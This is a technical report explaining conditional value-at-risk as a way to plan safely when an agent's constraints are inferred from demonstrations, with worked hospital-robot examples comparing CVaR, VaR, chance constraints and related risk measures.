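# Conditional value-at-risk for planning with inferred constraints

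## Inferred constraints and the spread of costs they leave

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst few per cent of possible cases. Banks use it, often under the name expected shortfall, to judge the risk of portfolios. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents choosing actions over time to earn reward, also apply it to the harm an agent may do because it does not know exactly which safety rules apply to it.

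That ignorance is common, because people follow many rules that nobody has written down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway. The right distance between two cars depends on their speed, the traffic and the weather, and an engineer would struggle to put it into a formula. An agent can instead infer the rule by watching good drivers. But a limited set of demonstrations usually leaves several candidate rules, some more probable than others, and the agent has to choose a course of action without knowing which one is right.

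### Costs, budgets and occupancy

The usual model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ, below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π sets the probability of each action in each state. The constrained version adds a cost function c(s,a), which assigns a cost to each state and action, and a budget d, the largest cumulative cost the constraint allows. The agent's problem is then to

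maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ d.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) states the problem in this form, with a separate limit for each of several constraints. One constraint is enough for what follows. When costs are never negative and the budget is zero, the constraint is hard, so every path the agent might take must have zero cost. A positive budget makes it soft. Liu and colleagues point out that a soft constraint permits visits to very costly states if they are rare. For example, without discounting, a budget of 1 lets the agent enter a state of cost 100 in one run out of a hundred.

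Planning becomes much easier after a change of variable. The occupancy measure ρ_π(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times policy π takes action a in state s:

ρ_π(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

(Liu and colleagues multiply it by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to one, which only rescales the budget.) The expected cost at time t is the probability of each state and action at that time multiplied by its cost, summed over all pairs. Weighting by γᵗ, adding over time and collecting the terms that belong to the same pair gives

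expected cumulative cost = Σ₍s,a₎ ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a).

For a fixed cost function, the expected cost is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ_π, so it is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. Suppose a robot must go through two doors to reach a ward, and takes each with probability p. If being in the ward has a cost of 10, the expected cost without discounting is 10p², which is quadratic in p but linear in the ward's occupancy, p².

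A planner can therefore search over occupancy measures directly. A table of non-negative numbers ρ(s,a) is a valid occupancy measure if the total occupancy of each state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the occupancy that flows into it. The corresponding policy is π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_b ρ(s,b). If an agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies, its occupancy measure is the average of their occupancy measures, and its cost is the average of their costs.

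### From demonstrations to a posterior

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a cost function from demonstrations. Most methods assume the reward is known because, as Liu and colleagues note, many combinations of reward and constraint could otherwise explain the same behaviour. Even with a known reward, more than one constraint can fit the demonstrations. In an example from their survey, an expert takes the long way round a grid. A forbidden region in the middle would explain the detour, but so would the same region with more forbidden cells along the top or bottom, where the expert had no reason to go.

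*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu and colleagues, examines folding the constraint into the reward as a penalty and shows how this can go wrong. In one setting, a short path through some state earns 10, a longer path that avoids it earns 9, and the expert always takes the longer one. Either a ban on the state or a penalty of 1.5 explains this choice. If the longer path earns only 8 in a new setting, an agent with the penalty goes through the state, because 10 minus 1.5 is more than 8, while an agent with the ban still avoids it. A constraint carries over to new tasks and a penalty may not, which is a good reason to give costs their own function and budget.

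Early methods returned a single set of constraints. Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) looks for the set that makes the demonstrations most probable, by forbidding high-reward paths that no demonstrator took. It can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so a single careless expert can cause the method to miss a real constraint. When several sets explain the data about equally well, the method returns only one.

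Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the candidate cost functions and assign each a probability. Their method, Bayesian inverse constrained reinforcement learning (BICRL), adapts an older technique for inferring rewards. A hypothesis θ is one candidate cost function. In BICRL, it labels each state as forbidden or allowed and includes one number λ that sets the penalty for entering a forbidden state. With twenty states, there are already more than a million ways to label them.

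To see how well a hypothesis fits, the algorithm solves the decision problem as if the hypothesis were true. The solution gives each action a value Q_θ(s,a), which is the immediate reward, less a penalty if the action leads into a forbidden state, plus the expected value of what comes next. The value of a state is V_θ(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_θ(s,a), and the model of the demonstrator is

P(a|s,θ) = exp(Q_θ(s,a) − V_θ(s)).

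Better actions are more probable under this rule, but an action has probability zero only if its value is minus infinity, so the model allows for mistakes. Multiplying these probabilities along a demonstration gives its likelihood, up to a factor that is the same for every hypothesis. Since the likelihood is a product over single steps, the method can also use fragments of a path or scattered state–action pairs.

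For example, a porter can push a cart through a corridor, for a reward of 2, or around it, for a reward of 1. With no rule in force, the model gives the corridor a probability of 0.73. If a rule puts a penalty of 3 on the corridor, the probability falls to 0.12. Seeing the porter go through once therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "no rule" by about six. Bayesian methods for inferring rewards, such as the one in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also multiply the Q-values by a constant that expresses confidence in the demonstrator. With that constant set to 5, the same observation multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The choice of constant therefore strongly affects the probability left on unlikely rules, which are the ones CVaR is concerned with.

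Bayes' rule then gives each hypothesis a posterior probability, its probability after seeing the demonstrations, which is proportional to its likelihood times its prior. Papadimitriou and colleagues start from an uninformative prior. Normalising the posterior by summing over millions of hypotheses is impractical, so the algorithm draws samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the hypotheses. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) gives the loop for a later, similar method. At each step, the walk picks a feature at random and either flips its mark or changes its penalty by a small random amount. If the new hypothesis explains the data at least as well as the current one, the walk moves there. If not, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new hypothesis's likelihood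 to the current one's, and otherwise stays put. The rule uses only ratios, so the normalising sum cancels. Run for long enough, the walk spends time at each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability, and the hypotheses it visits are the samples.

Most of the computation goes into solving a decision problem for every proposal. The same is true of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the usual remedy, which is to start from the policy for the previous proposal and update it, normally with a few steps of improvement. Papadimitriou and colleagues also offer a hierarchical version that infers constraints in parts of the state space and then joins the parts. They report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods gave.

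BICRL dates from 2022 and was tested mainly on discrete states. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 successor for continuous states that replaces the random walk with a neural network. For each state and action, the network outputs a distribution over how permissible the action is, and the cost is one minus that permissibility. The network can only represent distributions of a shape chosen in advance. Random-walk methods have also improved, at least for inferring rewards. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) samples Q-values together with rewards, handles continuous spaces and reportedly scales better than the older sampler. Papadimitriou and Brown use human rankings of groups of trajectories instead of demonstrations. Their likelihood can be computed without a new policy at each iteration, and their hypotheses allow a different penalty for each constraint.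 Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) learn a safe policy without recovering the constraints, so their method gives no posterior to plan against.

### One policy, many possible costs

Write C(π,θ) for the hypothesis cost, the expected cumulative cost of policy π if hypothesis θ is true:

C(π,θ) = Σ₍s,a₎ ρ_π(s,a) c_θ(s,a).

The hypotheses share the same transition dynamics but have different cost functions, so ρ_π is the same for all of them. For a fixed policy π, C(π,θ) is a random variable because θ follows the posterior. Estimating its distribution from the chain's samples takes only one inner product of ρ_π with each sampled cost function.

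The spread in this variable comes only from epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about which hypothesis is true and which more demonstrations can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains once the hypothesis is fixed, such as whether a patient steps into the corridor or which action a randomized policy picks. It adds no spread because C(π,θ) is already an expectation over it. For example, a policy that has a 1% chance of a cost of 100 under some hypothesis, and no cost otherwise, has the same C(π,θ) there as a policy that always has a cost of 1. Much of the work on CVaR in reinforcement learning applies it to the aleatoric uncertainty in the outcomes of single runs, whereas the CVaR of C(π,θ) accounts only for uncertainty about the hypothesis.

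In an example small enough to work by hand, a hospital robot with a budget of 1 delivers supplies by route A, B or C, or chooses among them at random. It has watched the staff and formed a posterior over three hypotheses. Under θ₁ there is no special rule, under θ₂ the robot should avoid patient areas, and under θ₃ it should avoid a sterile area.

| Route | Reward | Cost under θ₁, no special rule (0.90) | Cost under θ₂, avoid patient areas (0.07) | Cost under θ₃, avoid sterile area (0.03) | Mean cost |
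|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 1.27 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.165 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot gave the three hypotheses equal prior weight, these probabilities mean that the staff's behaviour was thirty times as likely under θ₁ as under θ₃. A Markov chain sampling from them would spend about 30 of every 1,000 steps at θ₃. The example takes the costs as given. Whether a robot could learn from demonstrations that one violation costs 40 and another 2 is a serious question that needs separate evidence.

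The robot makes one decision, so its occupancy measure is the three probabilities with which it picks the routes. Choosing A and C half the time each gives an expected reward of 7.5 and expected costs of 0, 0.5 and 20 under the three hypotheses. Under θ₃, the cost on any given day is either 40 or 0. This variation is aleatoric because it comes from the random choice of route, and the expected cost of 20 averages over it. The spread from 0 to 20 across the hypotheses is epistemic, and averaging over the route choice does not remove it.

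### What averaging removes

The simplest way to plan with a posterior is to require that the average hypothesis cost stay within the budget. Writing p(θ) for the posterior, that average is

Σ_θ p(θ) C(π,θ) = Σ_θ p(θ) Σ₍s,a₎ ρ_π(s,a) c_θ(s,a) = Σ₍s,a₎ ρ_π(s,a) c̄(s,a), where c̄(s,a) = Σ_θ p(θ) c_θ(s,a).

The middle step swaps the order of two sums, which linearity allows. The last expression is the expected cost in an ordinary constrained problem with one known cost function, c̄. So a planner that limits the average cost behaves exactly as if c̄ were known to be the true cost function. Route A has a mean cost of 0.07 × 1 + 0.03 × 40 = 1.27, so this planner would treat it the same as a route that cost 1.27 under every hypothesis.

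Excess cost is the hypothesis cost minus the budget. For route A it is −1, 0 and 39 under the three hypotheses, and the probability-weighted average is −0.90 + 0 + 1.17 = 0.27. In this average, the budget left unused if there is no special rule offsets most of the overrun in the sterile area. That would be reasonable if different hypotheses were true on different days, but only one is true, and if it is θ₃, the savings the robot would have made under θ₁ do not reduce the overrun.

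A posterior over rewards can also be reduced to its mean, and this is often useful. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) recounts Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 proof that optimising for the mean of the reward posterior minimises the expected loss of the resulting policy. The mean is therefore enough when only the average result matters, but not for safety constraints, which people impose because they care about more than the average.

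The spread is still lost when a method assigns a cost to a whole trajectory instead of adding up costs step by step. The hypothesis cost is then no longer linear in the occupancy measure, but it is still an average over trajectories, so the two sums can be swapped as before and a mean trajectory cost replaces c̄. A planner also cannot always compute c̄ from summary estimates. Liu and colleagues give BICRL's posterior means separately for the marks and the penalty, and the product of the two is not in general the mean cost. Suppose half the posterior forbids a state with λ = 10, and the other half allows it and has λ = 2 for states elsewhere. The product of the means is 0.5 × 6 = 3, but the mean cost of the state is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

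The other common shortcut, planning with only the most probable hypothesis, loses the spread of costs more crudely. For the robot that hypothesis is θ₁, under which every route has zero cost, so the 10% of the posterior on hypotheses where some route has a cost doesn't affect the plan. The shortcut gets worse as the number of hypotheses grows, because the most probable of a million patterns of marks may be very improbable.

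Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a more cautious single estimate. The user sets a confidence level, and the method returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as restrictive as the true one. This takes the spread into account and helps the user decide when there are enough demonstrations. But the planner still receives only one constraint, so it has no information about whether the hypotheses beyond the chosen level are slightly worse or forty times worse. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mentions work that keeps the distribution over rewards and optimises its CVaR instead of the expected return. For route A, the corresponding distribution is a cost of 0 with probability 0.90, 1 with probability 0.07 and 40 with probability 0.03, and a planner needs this distribution to limit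 the risk from the cost of 40.

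## Limiting how often and limiting how badly

A planner can limit this risk in more than one way, and the most familiar is to restrict how probable a violation is. A chance constraint requires that the posterior probability of violation be at most ε:

P(C(π,θ) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − ε.

The probability here is over hypotheses, not single runs. With ε = 5% and a budget of 1, the hospital robot may take route A, which exceeds the budget only under θ₃ and so has a 3% probability of violation. It cannot take route B, which costs 1.5 under θ₂ and 2 under θ₃, because both costs exceed the budget and the two hypotheses have a combined probability of 10%. Route C is allowed because it has no cost under any hypothesis.

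*Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes a chance constraint as a compromise with requiring a constraint to hold in every possible case, which may be too costly or even impossible. An agent that infers its constraints needs a compromise of this kind. Methods like BICRL allow for mistakes by the demonstrator, so no finite set of demonstrations reduces the probability of a hypothesis to exactly zero. A robot that had to satisfy every hypothesis would have to follow any rule its designers included among the hypotheses, even one that the staff broke every day.

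### From a probability to a quantile

A planner can impose a chance constraint by leaving out the hypotheses under which it is allowed to violate the constraint. In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) draw samples from a posterior, keep a subset whose combined weight reaches the required confidence, and impose the constraint on every sample in the subset. For the robot, θ₁ and θ₂ have a combined probability of 97%, so the planner can drop θ₃ and require only that the cost be at most 1 under the other two. Route A meets that requirement and has the highest reward. The plan would be the same if the cost under θ₃ were 4,000 instead of 40, because the planner ignores θ₃.

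A chance constraint can also take the form of a limit on a quantile. The value-at-risk (VaR) of the hypothesis cost at level α is the smallest value that the cost stays at or below with probability at least α:

VaR_α(C) = min{z : P(C ≤ z) ≥ α}.

With α = 1 − ε, the chance constraint holds exactly when VaR_α(C) ≤ d. If the chance constraint holds, the budget d is one of the values z in the definition of VaR, so the smallest such value is at most d. Conversely, if VaR is at most d, the cost stays at or below d at least as often as it stays at or below VaR, which is at least a fraction α of the time. For route A, the cost is at most 0 with probability 0.90 and at most 1 with probability 0.97, so its VaR at the 95% level is 1. The VaR at the same level is 1.5 for route B and 0 for route C.

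*Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) applies VaR to a posterior inferred from demonstrations, though the posterior is over reward functions rather than costs. Its example is a robot that lifts patients out of bed and arrives from the factory with a policy for the average patient. Before the robot lifts someone with a back injury, an experienced person demonstrates the lift, and the robot infers a posterior over the rewards the demonstrator might be pursuing. For each sampled reward function, the algorithm computes how far the factory policy falls short of the best policy. The VaR of that shortfall measures how safe the factory policy is.

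Brown and Niekum chose VaR as a compromise because they found the average shortfall not cautious enough and the worst case too sensitive to extreme reward functions that may not match the demonstrations. Their own worst-case bound, which they use as a baseline, assumes that the demonstrator cares only about the feature on which the robot's behaviour differs most from the demonstrator's, however unlikely that is.

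VaR has its own weakness, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) consider very serious in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. It gives no information about the size of losses beyond the threshold. Route A has a VaR of 1 whether the sterile area costs 40 or 4,000. VaR can also jump when the level changes slightly. Route A's VaR is 1 at a level of 97% and 40 at 97.1%, so a small change in a level chosen by convention determines whether the sterile area counts at all.

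### Averaging the worst 5 per cent

Conditional value-at-risk is the average hypothesis cost over the worst 1 − α of posterior probability. To compute it at α = 0.95, rank the hypotheses from the most costly to the least and take probability from the top until it adds up to 5%. For route A, θ₃ provides 3% and θ₂ provides the remaining 2%, although θ₂ has a probability of 7% in all:

CVaR₀.₉₅(A) = (0.03 × 40 + 0.02 × 1) / 0.05 = 24.4.

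For route B, the same calculation gives (0.03 × 2 + 0.02 × 1.5) / 0.05 = 1.8, and for route C it gives 0.

Route A is safer than route B by probability of violation (3% against 10%), but route B is much safer by CVaR (1.8 against 24.4). The order changes because CVaR depends on how far over budget each route goes. Route B is over budget under more hypotheses, but never by more than 1, while route A can be over by 39. Neither route satisfies CVaR ≤ 1, so a planner that had to pick a single route under that limit would pick C.

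Many papers describe CVaR more simply, as the average of the costs at or above VaR. This is correct for a continuous distribution, because exactly 5% of the probability lies at or above the 95% quantile. With a posterior over a finite set of hypotheses, the costs at or above VaR usually have a total probability of more than 5%. For route A, VaR is 1, and the hypotheses that cost at least that much, θ₂ and θ₃, have a combined probability of 10%. Their average cost is 1.27 / 0.10 = 12.7, about half the true CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that this kind of average is the CVaR at a lower level, which is 90% here because the other hypotheses have a combined probability of 90%.

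The error can be much larger when most hypotheses have no cost, which is common with inferred constraints. Suppose the robot finds a variant of route A that avoids the patient areas, so the cost under θ₂ falls from 1 to 0 while the cost under θ₃ stays at 40. The variant's VaR is 0. Since no hypothesis has a cost below 0, the simple definition averages over the whole posterior and gives the posterior mean, 1.2. By that definition, the risk has fallen from 12.7 to 1.2, but the average over the worst 5% has only fallen from 24.4 to 24.

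Averaging only the costs strictly above VaR fails in the opposite direction. For route A it gives 40, because it leaves out the 2% of the tail that belongs to θ₂, and for route C it gives nothing, because no hypothesis has a cost above 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR always lies between the two simple averages when both exist. They also give a formula for it as a weighted average of VaR and the mean cost strictly above VaR. The weight on VaR is the share of the tail that the hypotheses at the threshold have to fill:

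w = [P(C ≤ VaR) − α] / (1 − α).

For route A, w = (0.97 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.4, so CVaR is again 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 40 = 24.4. Because CVaR counts only part of a hypothesis's probability where necessary, it changes continuously with the level. For route A it rises steadily from 12.7 at a level of 90% to 40 at 97%, and stays there.

### A formula that finds the tail by itself

Ranking the hypotheses is easy for one policy, but a planner has to compare many policies, and the ranking can be different for each of them. The standard remedy is a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, a paper about portfolios:

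CVaR_α(C) = min over σ of { σ + E[(C − σ)₊] / (1 − α) },

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the expectation is over the posterior. The number σ is a trial threshold. For route A at the 95% level, σ = 0 gives 1.27 / 0.05 = 25.4, σ = 1 gives 1 + 1.17 / 0.05 = 24.4, σ = 2 gives 24.8 and σ = 40 gives 40. The minimum is at σ = 1, which is the VaR, and the value there is the CVaR.

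The proof of the formula has two steps. The first shows that no choice of σ can give a result below CVaR. Any cost C is at most σ plus its excess over σ, (C − σ)₊, so averaging over the worst 5% shows that CVaR is at most σ plus the average excess in that tail. That average is the sum of probability times excess over the tail, divided by 0.05. Extending the sum to the whole posterior can only increase it, because (C − σ)₊ is never negative, and gives the expression in the formula.

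Second, setting σ = VaR gives exactly CVaR. Every cost in the tail is then at least σ, so σ plus the excess equals the cost. No cost outside the tail is above σ, so extending the sum beyond the tail adds nothing. A hypothesis whose cost is exactly VaR has zero excess, so it doesn't matter how much of its probability belongs to the tail. The formula is therefore correct even when the tail includes only part of a hypothesis's probability, and we don't need to work out how much.

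The slope of the expression gives the same result. A small increase in σ raises the first term by that amount and lowers the second by P(C > σ) / 0.05 times that amount. For route A, 10% of the posterior lies above any σ between 0 and 1, so each unit of increase adds 1 to the first term and subtracts 2 from the second. Between 1 and 40, only 3% lies above σ, so each unit adds 1 and subtracts 0.6. The best threshold is where the probability above σ drops below 5%, which for route A is at σ = 1.

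Since every σ gives an upper bound, finding one that makes the expression at most d is enough to prove that CVaR ≤ d. A planner can treat σ as another variable and choose it together with the policy, which makes CVaR practical in large problems. Go and colleagues describe CVaR as the mean at or above the quantile but compute it with this formula, so the loose wording does not affect their calculations.

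The meaning of α varies between papers. For Rockafellar and Uryasev, as in this report, α is the level, so 0.95 means the worst 5%. For Nemirovski and Shapiro, α is the permitted probability of violation, which this report calls ε. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses both meanings. It first defines CVaR as the expected value of the worst α of costs, but a later formula averages over the part of the distribution above the α-quantile. At α = 0.05, the definition covers the worst 5% and the formula covers the worst 95%. For route A, the averages over those two tails are 24.4 and about 1.3. If a paper's formula divides by 1 − α, its α is the level, and if it divides by α, its α is the size of the tail.

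Conventions also differ in sign. When CVaR is defined on rewards, it is the average of the lower tail, where the poor results are, and the aim is to maximize it. Route A then has returns of 0, −1 and −40, and the lowest 5% average −24.4. Changing the sign gives the CVaR of the cost, 24.4.

### A limit on CVaR is a stricter chance constraint, and more

The costs in the worst 5% are all at least as large as VaR, so their average, CVaR, is too. If CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, then VaR_α(C) ≤ d, and the chance constraint holds at the same level. The converse does not hold, because route A's VaR of 1 is within the budget but its CVaR of 24.4 is not.

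A limit on CVaR still allows some violations. If a route has no cost under θ₁ and costs c₂ and c₃ under the other hypotheses, with c₃ the larger, its CVaR at the 95% level is 0.4 c₂ + 0.6 c₃. If c₂ = 0, the robot may therefore accept a cost of up to 1.67 under θ₃, which is over budget. A chance constraint would put no limit on that cost.

Nemirovski and Shapiro derive the same implication in a way that shows where CVaR comes from. The probability of violation is the average of a step function, which is 0 for costs within the budget and 1 for costs above it. They replace the step with a ramp that is zero until the cost is within t of the budget, then rises in a straight line through 1 at the budget. The ramp is always at least as high as the step, so its average is at least the probability of violation. If the average of the ramp is at most ε for some t, the chance constraint holds. Substituting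 σ = d − t and rearranging turns this condition into the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with a limit of d.

The step gives every violation the same weight, while the ramp gives larger violations more weight, so CVaR accounts for the size of a violation. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that no other convex, non-decreasing function used in place of the ramp gives a tighter bound. They call CVaR a convex conservative approximation of the chance constraint. It is conservative because every policy that passes the CVaR limit also passes the chance constraint. It is convex, so it gives the planner a kind of problem that computers solve reliably, which a chance constraint often does not. They note that the expectation in the formula can be hard to compute for some continuous distributions, but for a finite set of hypotheses it is only a sum.

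How much stricter the CVaR limit is depends on the shape of the posterior. Suppose the posterior over cost functions is Gaussian. For a fixed policy, C(π,θ) is linear in the costs, so it is Gaussian too, with some mean m and standard deviation s. At the 95% level,

VaR = m + 1.645 s and CVaR = m + 2.063 s.

The second multiplier, 2.063, is the height of the standard normal curve at 1.645, divided by 0.05. A Gaussian variable stays below m + 2.063 s with a probability of 98%, so a limit on CVaR at the 95% level is the same as a chance constraint with ε = 2%, whatever the policy's mean and spread. With a Gaussian posterior, a planner can therefore get the same result from a slightly stricter chance constraint as from CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev also describe the two measures as equivalent for normal distributions.

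A posterior over forbidden states, however, usually puts most of its probability on zero cost and the rest on a few unlikely hypotheses with much higher costs. Tightening the chance constraint to ε = 2% would rule out route A, but only because θ₃ currently has a probability of 3%. If a few more demonstrations reduced that to 1.9% and moved the difference to θ₁, the stricter constraint would admit route A again, with its cost of 40, although its CVaR would still be 15.8.

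The same objection applies to computing CVaR from a Gaussian approximation. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, criticise an earlier algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, for assuming Gaussian costs to get a closed formula, since the assumption can fail when costs are heavy-tailed or have several peaks. Route A has a mean of 1.27 and a standard deviation of 6.8, so the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of about 15.3 instead of 24.4. An algorithm that assumes Gaussian costs is in effect enforcing a quantile limit, because for a Gaussian distribution any limit on CVaR is equivalent to a limit on some quantile.

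### Two related limits

An integrated chance constraint limits the expected amount by which the cost exceeds the budget, counting hypotheses within the budget as zero:

E[(C − d)₊] ≤ β.

Unused budget no longer offsets an overrun, so the expected overrun for route A is 0.03 × 39 = 1.17, compared with an average excess cost of 0.27. For route B, the expected overrun is 0.07 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.065. Setting σ = d in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows that an integrated chance constraint also keeps CVaR at or below d + β / (1 − α). For route B, this bound is 1 + 0.065 / 0.05 = 2.3, and the true CVaR is 1.8.

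The expected excess combines probability and size, so a 3% probability of going over the limit by 39 counts the same as going over by 1.17 under every hypothesis. CVaR separates these cases because it averages over the worst 5%, which gives 24.4 for route A and 2.17 for a policy that is always over by 1.17.

Buffered probability of exceedance expresses CVaR as a probability. It is the size of the worst tail whose average cost equals the budget. For route B, θ₂ and θ₃ make up 10% of the posterior and have an average cost of 1.65. Adding another 6.5% from θ₁, where the cost is zero, brings the average down to the budget of 1, so the buffered probability is 16.5%. For route A, even the whole posterior has an average cost of 1.27, which is still above the budget, so the buffered probability is 100%.

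Apart from ties, CVaR is within the budget at level α exactly when the buffered probability is at most 1 − α. The buffered probability is also the tightest upper bound on the probability of violation that Nemirovski and Shapiro's ramp can give, so it is never smaller than that probability. The buffered probability may suit people who have to set a limit and find "at most 5%" easier to discuss than an average cost. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) covers both quantities for the distributions most common in practice.

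| Route | Reward | Probability of violation | VaR (95%) | CVaR (95%) | Expected excess | Buffered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3% | 1 | 24.4 | 1.17 | 100% |
| B | 8 | 10% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.065 | 16.5% |
| C | 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Route A is safer than route B by probability of violation and by VaR, but route B is safer by the other three measures, which all depend on the size of the overrun.

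### Which randomness the tail covers

A CVaR limit can apply to the hypothesis cost or, as in much of reinforcement learning, to the cost of a single run. Two further policies for the robot show how much this choice matters. Policy D collides on one run in a hundred, and a collision costs 100 under every hypothesis. Policy E never collides, but on every run it crosses an area that is forbidden, at a cost of 100, under one hypothesis with a probability of 1%.

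Both policies have a mean cost of 1. Under policy D, the hypothesis cost is 1 whichever hypothesis is true, so the CVaR over the posterior is also 1. Under policy E, the hypothesis cost is 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, so the CVaR over the posterior is 0.01 × 100 / 0.05 = 20.

When both the hypothesis and the events of a run are unknown, the cost of a single run (an episode) is 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0 under either policy, so the per-episode CVaR is 20 for both. The difference between the policies shows up only when the robot repeats the task. Over 1,000 runs, policy D leads to about ten collisions under every hypothesis, while policy E leads to either no violations or 1,000, depending on which hypothesis is true.

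A budget on expected cumulative cost limits the average over many runs, and the CVaR over the posterior is the right quantity for such a budget. With d = 1, policy D is certain to meet the constraint, and policy E has a 1% probability of exceeding it by 99. But people who could not accept even one collision could not tell from policy D's figure of 1 that the policy was unsuitable for them. They would need either a per-episode limit or a much smaller budget.

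McCarthy and colleagues use the per-episode version to reduce rare, catastrophic violations caused by randomness in the environment. In one test, a maze has a short path, where a guard occasionally appears and imposes a high cost, and a long path, which has a fixed cost within the limit. An earlier CVaR method was so cautious while learning that it sometimes failed to reach the goal by either path. Their algorithm explores more optimistically and finds the long path.

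He and colleagues train a navigation robot in a similar way, with a cost of 1 for every step on which the robot is too close to an obstacle. They constrain the average total cost over the worst 1 − α of episodes. In their simulations the robot reached its goal 98.3% of the time and collided 1.7% of the time. A method that constrained only the expected cost had a lower average cost, 1.17 against 1.52, but collided more often, 4% of the time. One would hope for this pattern from a limit on the tail, but the spread between repetitions was larger than the difference. Another CVaR method in the same comparison collided 24% of the time, so the choice of risk measure was clearly not the only factor.

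In both papers the cost function is known, so there is only one hypothesis. The hypothesis cost is therefore constant, and its CVaR equals the expected cost. Someone using these algorithms with inferred constraints might give them the average cost function c̄. This function assigns a cost of 1 to the questionable area, so every run of policy E has a cost of exactly 1 and the policy's per-episode CVaR is 1. The per-episode CVaR of policy D is still 20.

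| | Policy D: collision on 1% of runs | Policy E: forbidden area under a 1% hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR over the posterior | 1 | 20 |
| Per-episode CVaR, both uncertainties | 20 | 20 |
| Per-episode CVaR with the average cost function | 20 | 1 |

The last row is the reverse of the CVaR over the posterior. A planner that replaced the posterior with its mean and then applied a per-episode CVaR would protect the robot against unlucky episodes but not against uncertainty about the constraints.

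Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, bring per-episode CVaR into constraint inference. They argue that human experts often avoid risk, so an agent's policy must also avoid risk to reproduce their behaviour. Their algorithm learns the distribution of cumulative costs over trajectories and constrains a risk measure of it, such as CVaR. It handles epistemic uncertainty separately, by generating additional trajectories to train the cost model on more of the situations where it will be used. Their planner still uses a single cost model, so the constraint does not account for any remaining uncertainty about that model.

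A planner can also cover both uncertainties at once. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) optimise the CVaR of the total return when the agent does not know the transition probabilities. In their example, a taxi faces unknown traffic, an epistemic uncertainty because the system learns about it during the day. It also faces traffic lights and pedestrians, which remain random however much it learns. The worst journeys combine both. Earlier methods optimised the expected return over the worst few per cent of models, which is the same construction as the CVaR over the posterior here. Rigter and colleagues object that this averages away the randomness within each model.

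They prove that their criterion is equivalent to an expected value when an adversary can raise the probabilities of unfavourable models and of unfavourable events within a model, provided that the product of the two factors never exceeds a fixed limit, which is 20 for a 5% tail. Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 on one run in ten under a hypothesis with a probability of 10%, and no cost otherwise. Its expected cost under that hypothesis is 10, so its CVaR over the posterior is 10. The adversary can raise the probability of the hypothesis from 10% to 40%, a factor of 4, and the probability of the costly event from 10% to 50%, a factor of 5. The expected cost becomes 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20, which is the per-episode CVaR. For policy D, the adversary would apply the whole factor of 20 to the collision, and for policy E to the hypothesis.

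The method does not transfer directly to inferred constraints. An agent that is unsure about transitions observes them as it acts, so its beliefs improve, but an agent that infers constraints from demonstrations usually gets no signal when it breaks one. Per-episode CVaR also requires memory, because the best next action can depend on how much cost the agent has already accumulated, so He and colleagues add a running cost budget to the state. The CVaR over the posterior needs no such record, because the hypothesis cost depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure.

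### A quantile method for inferred constraints

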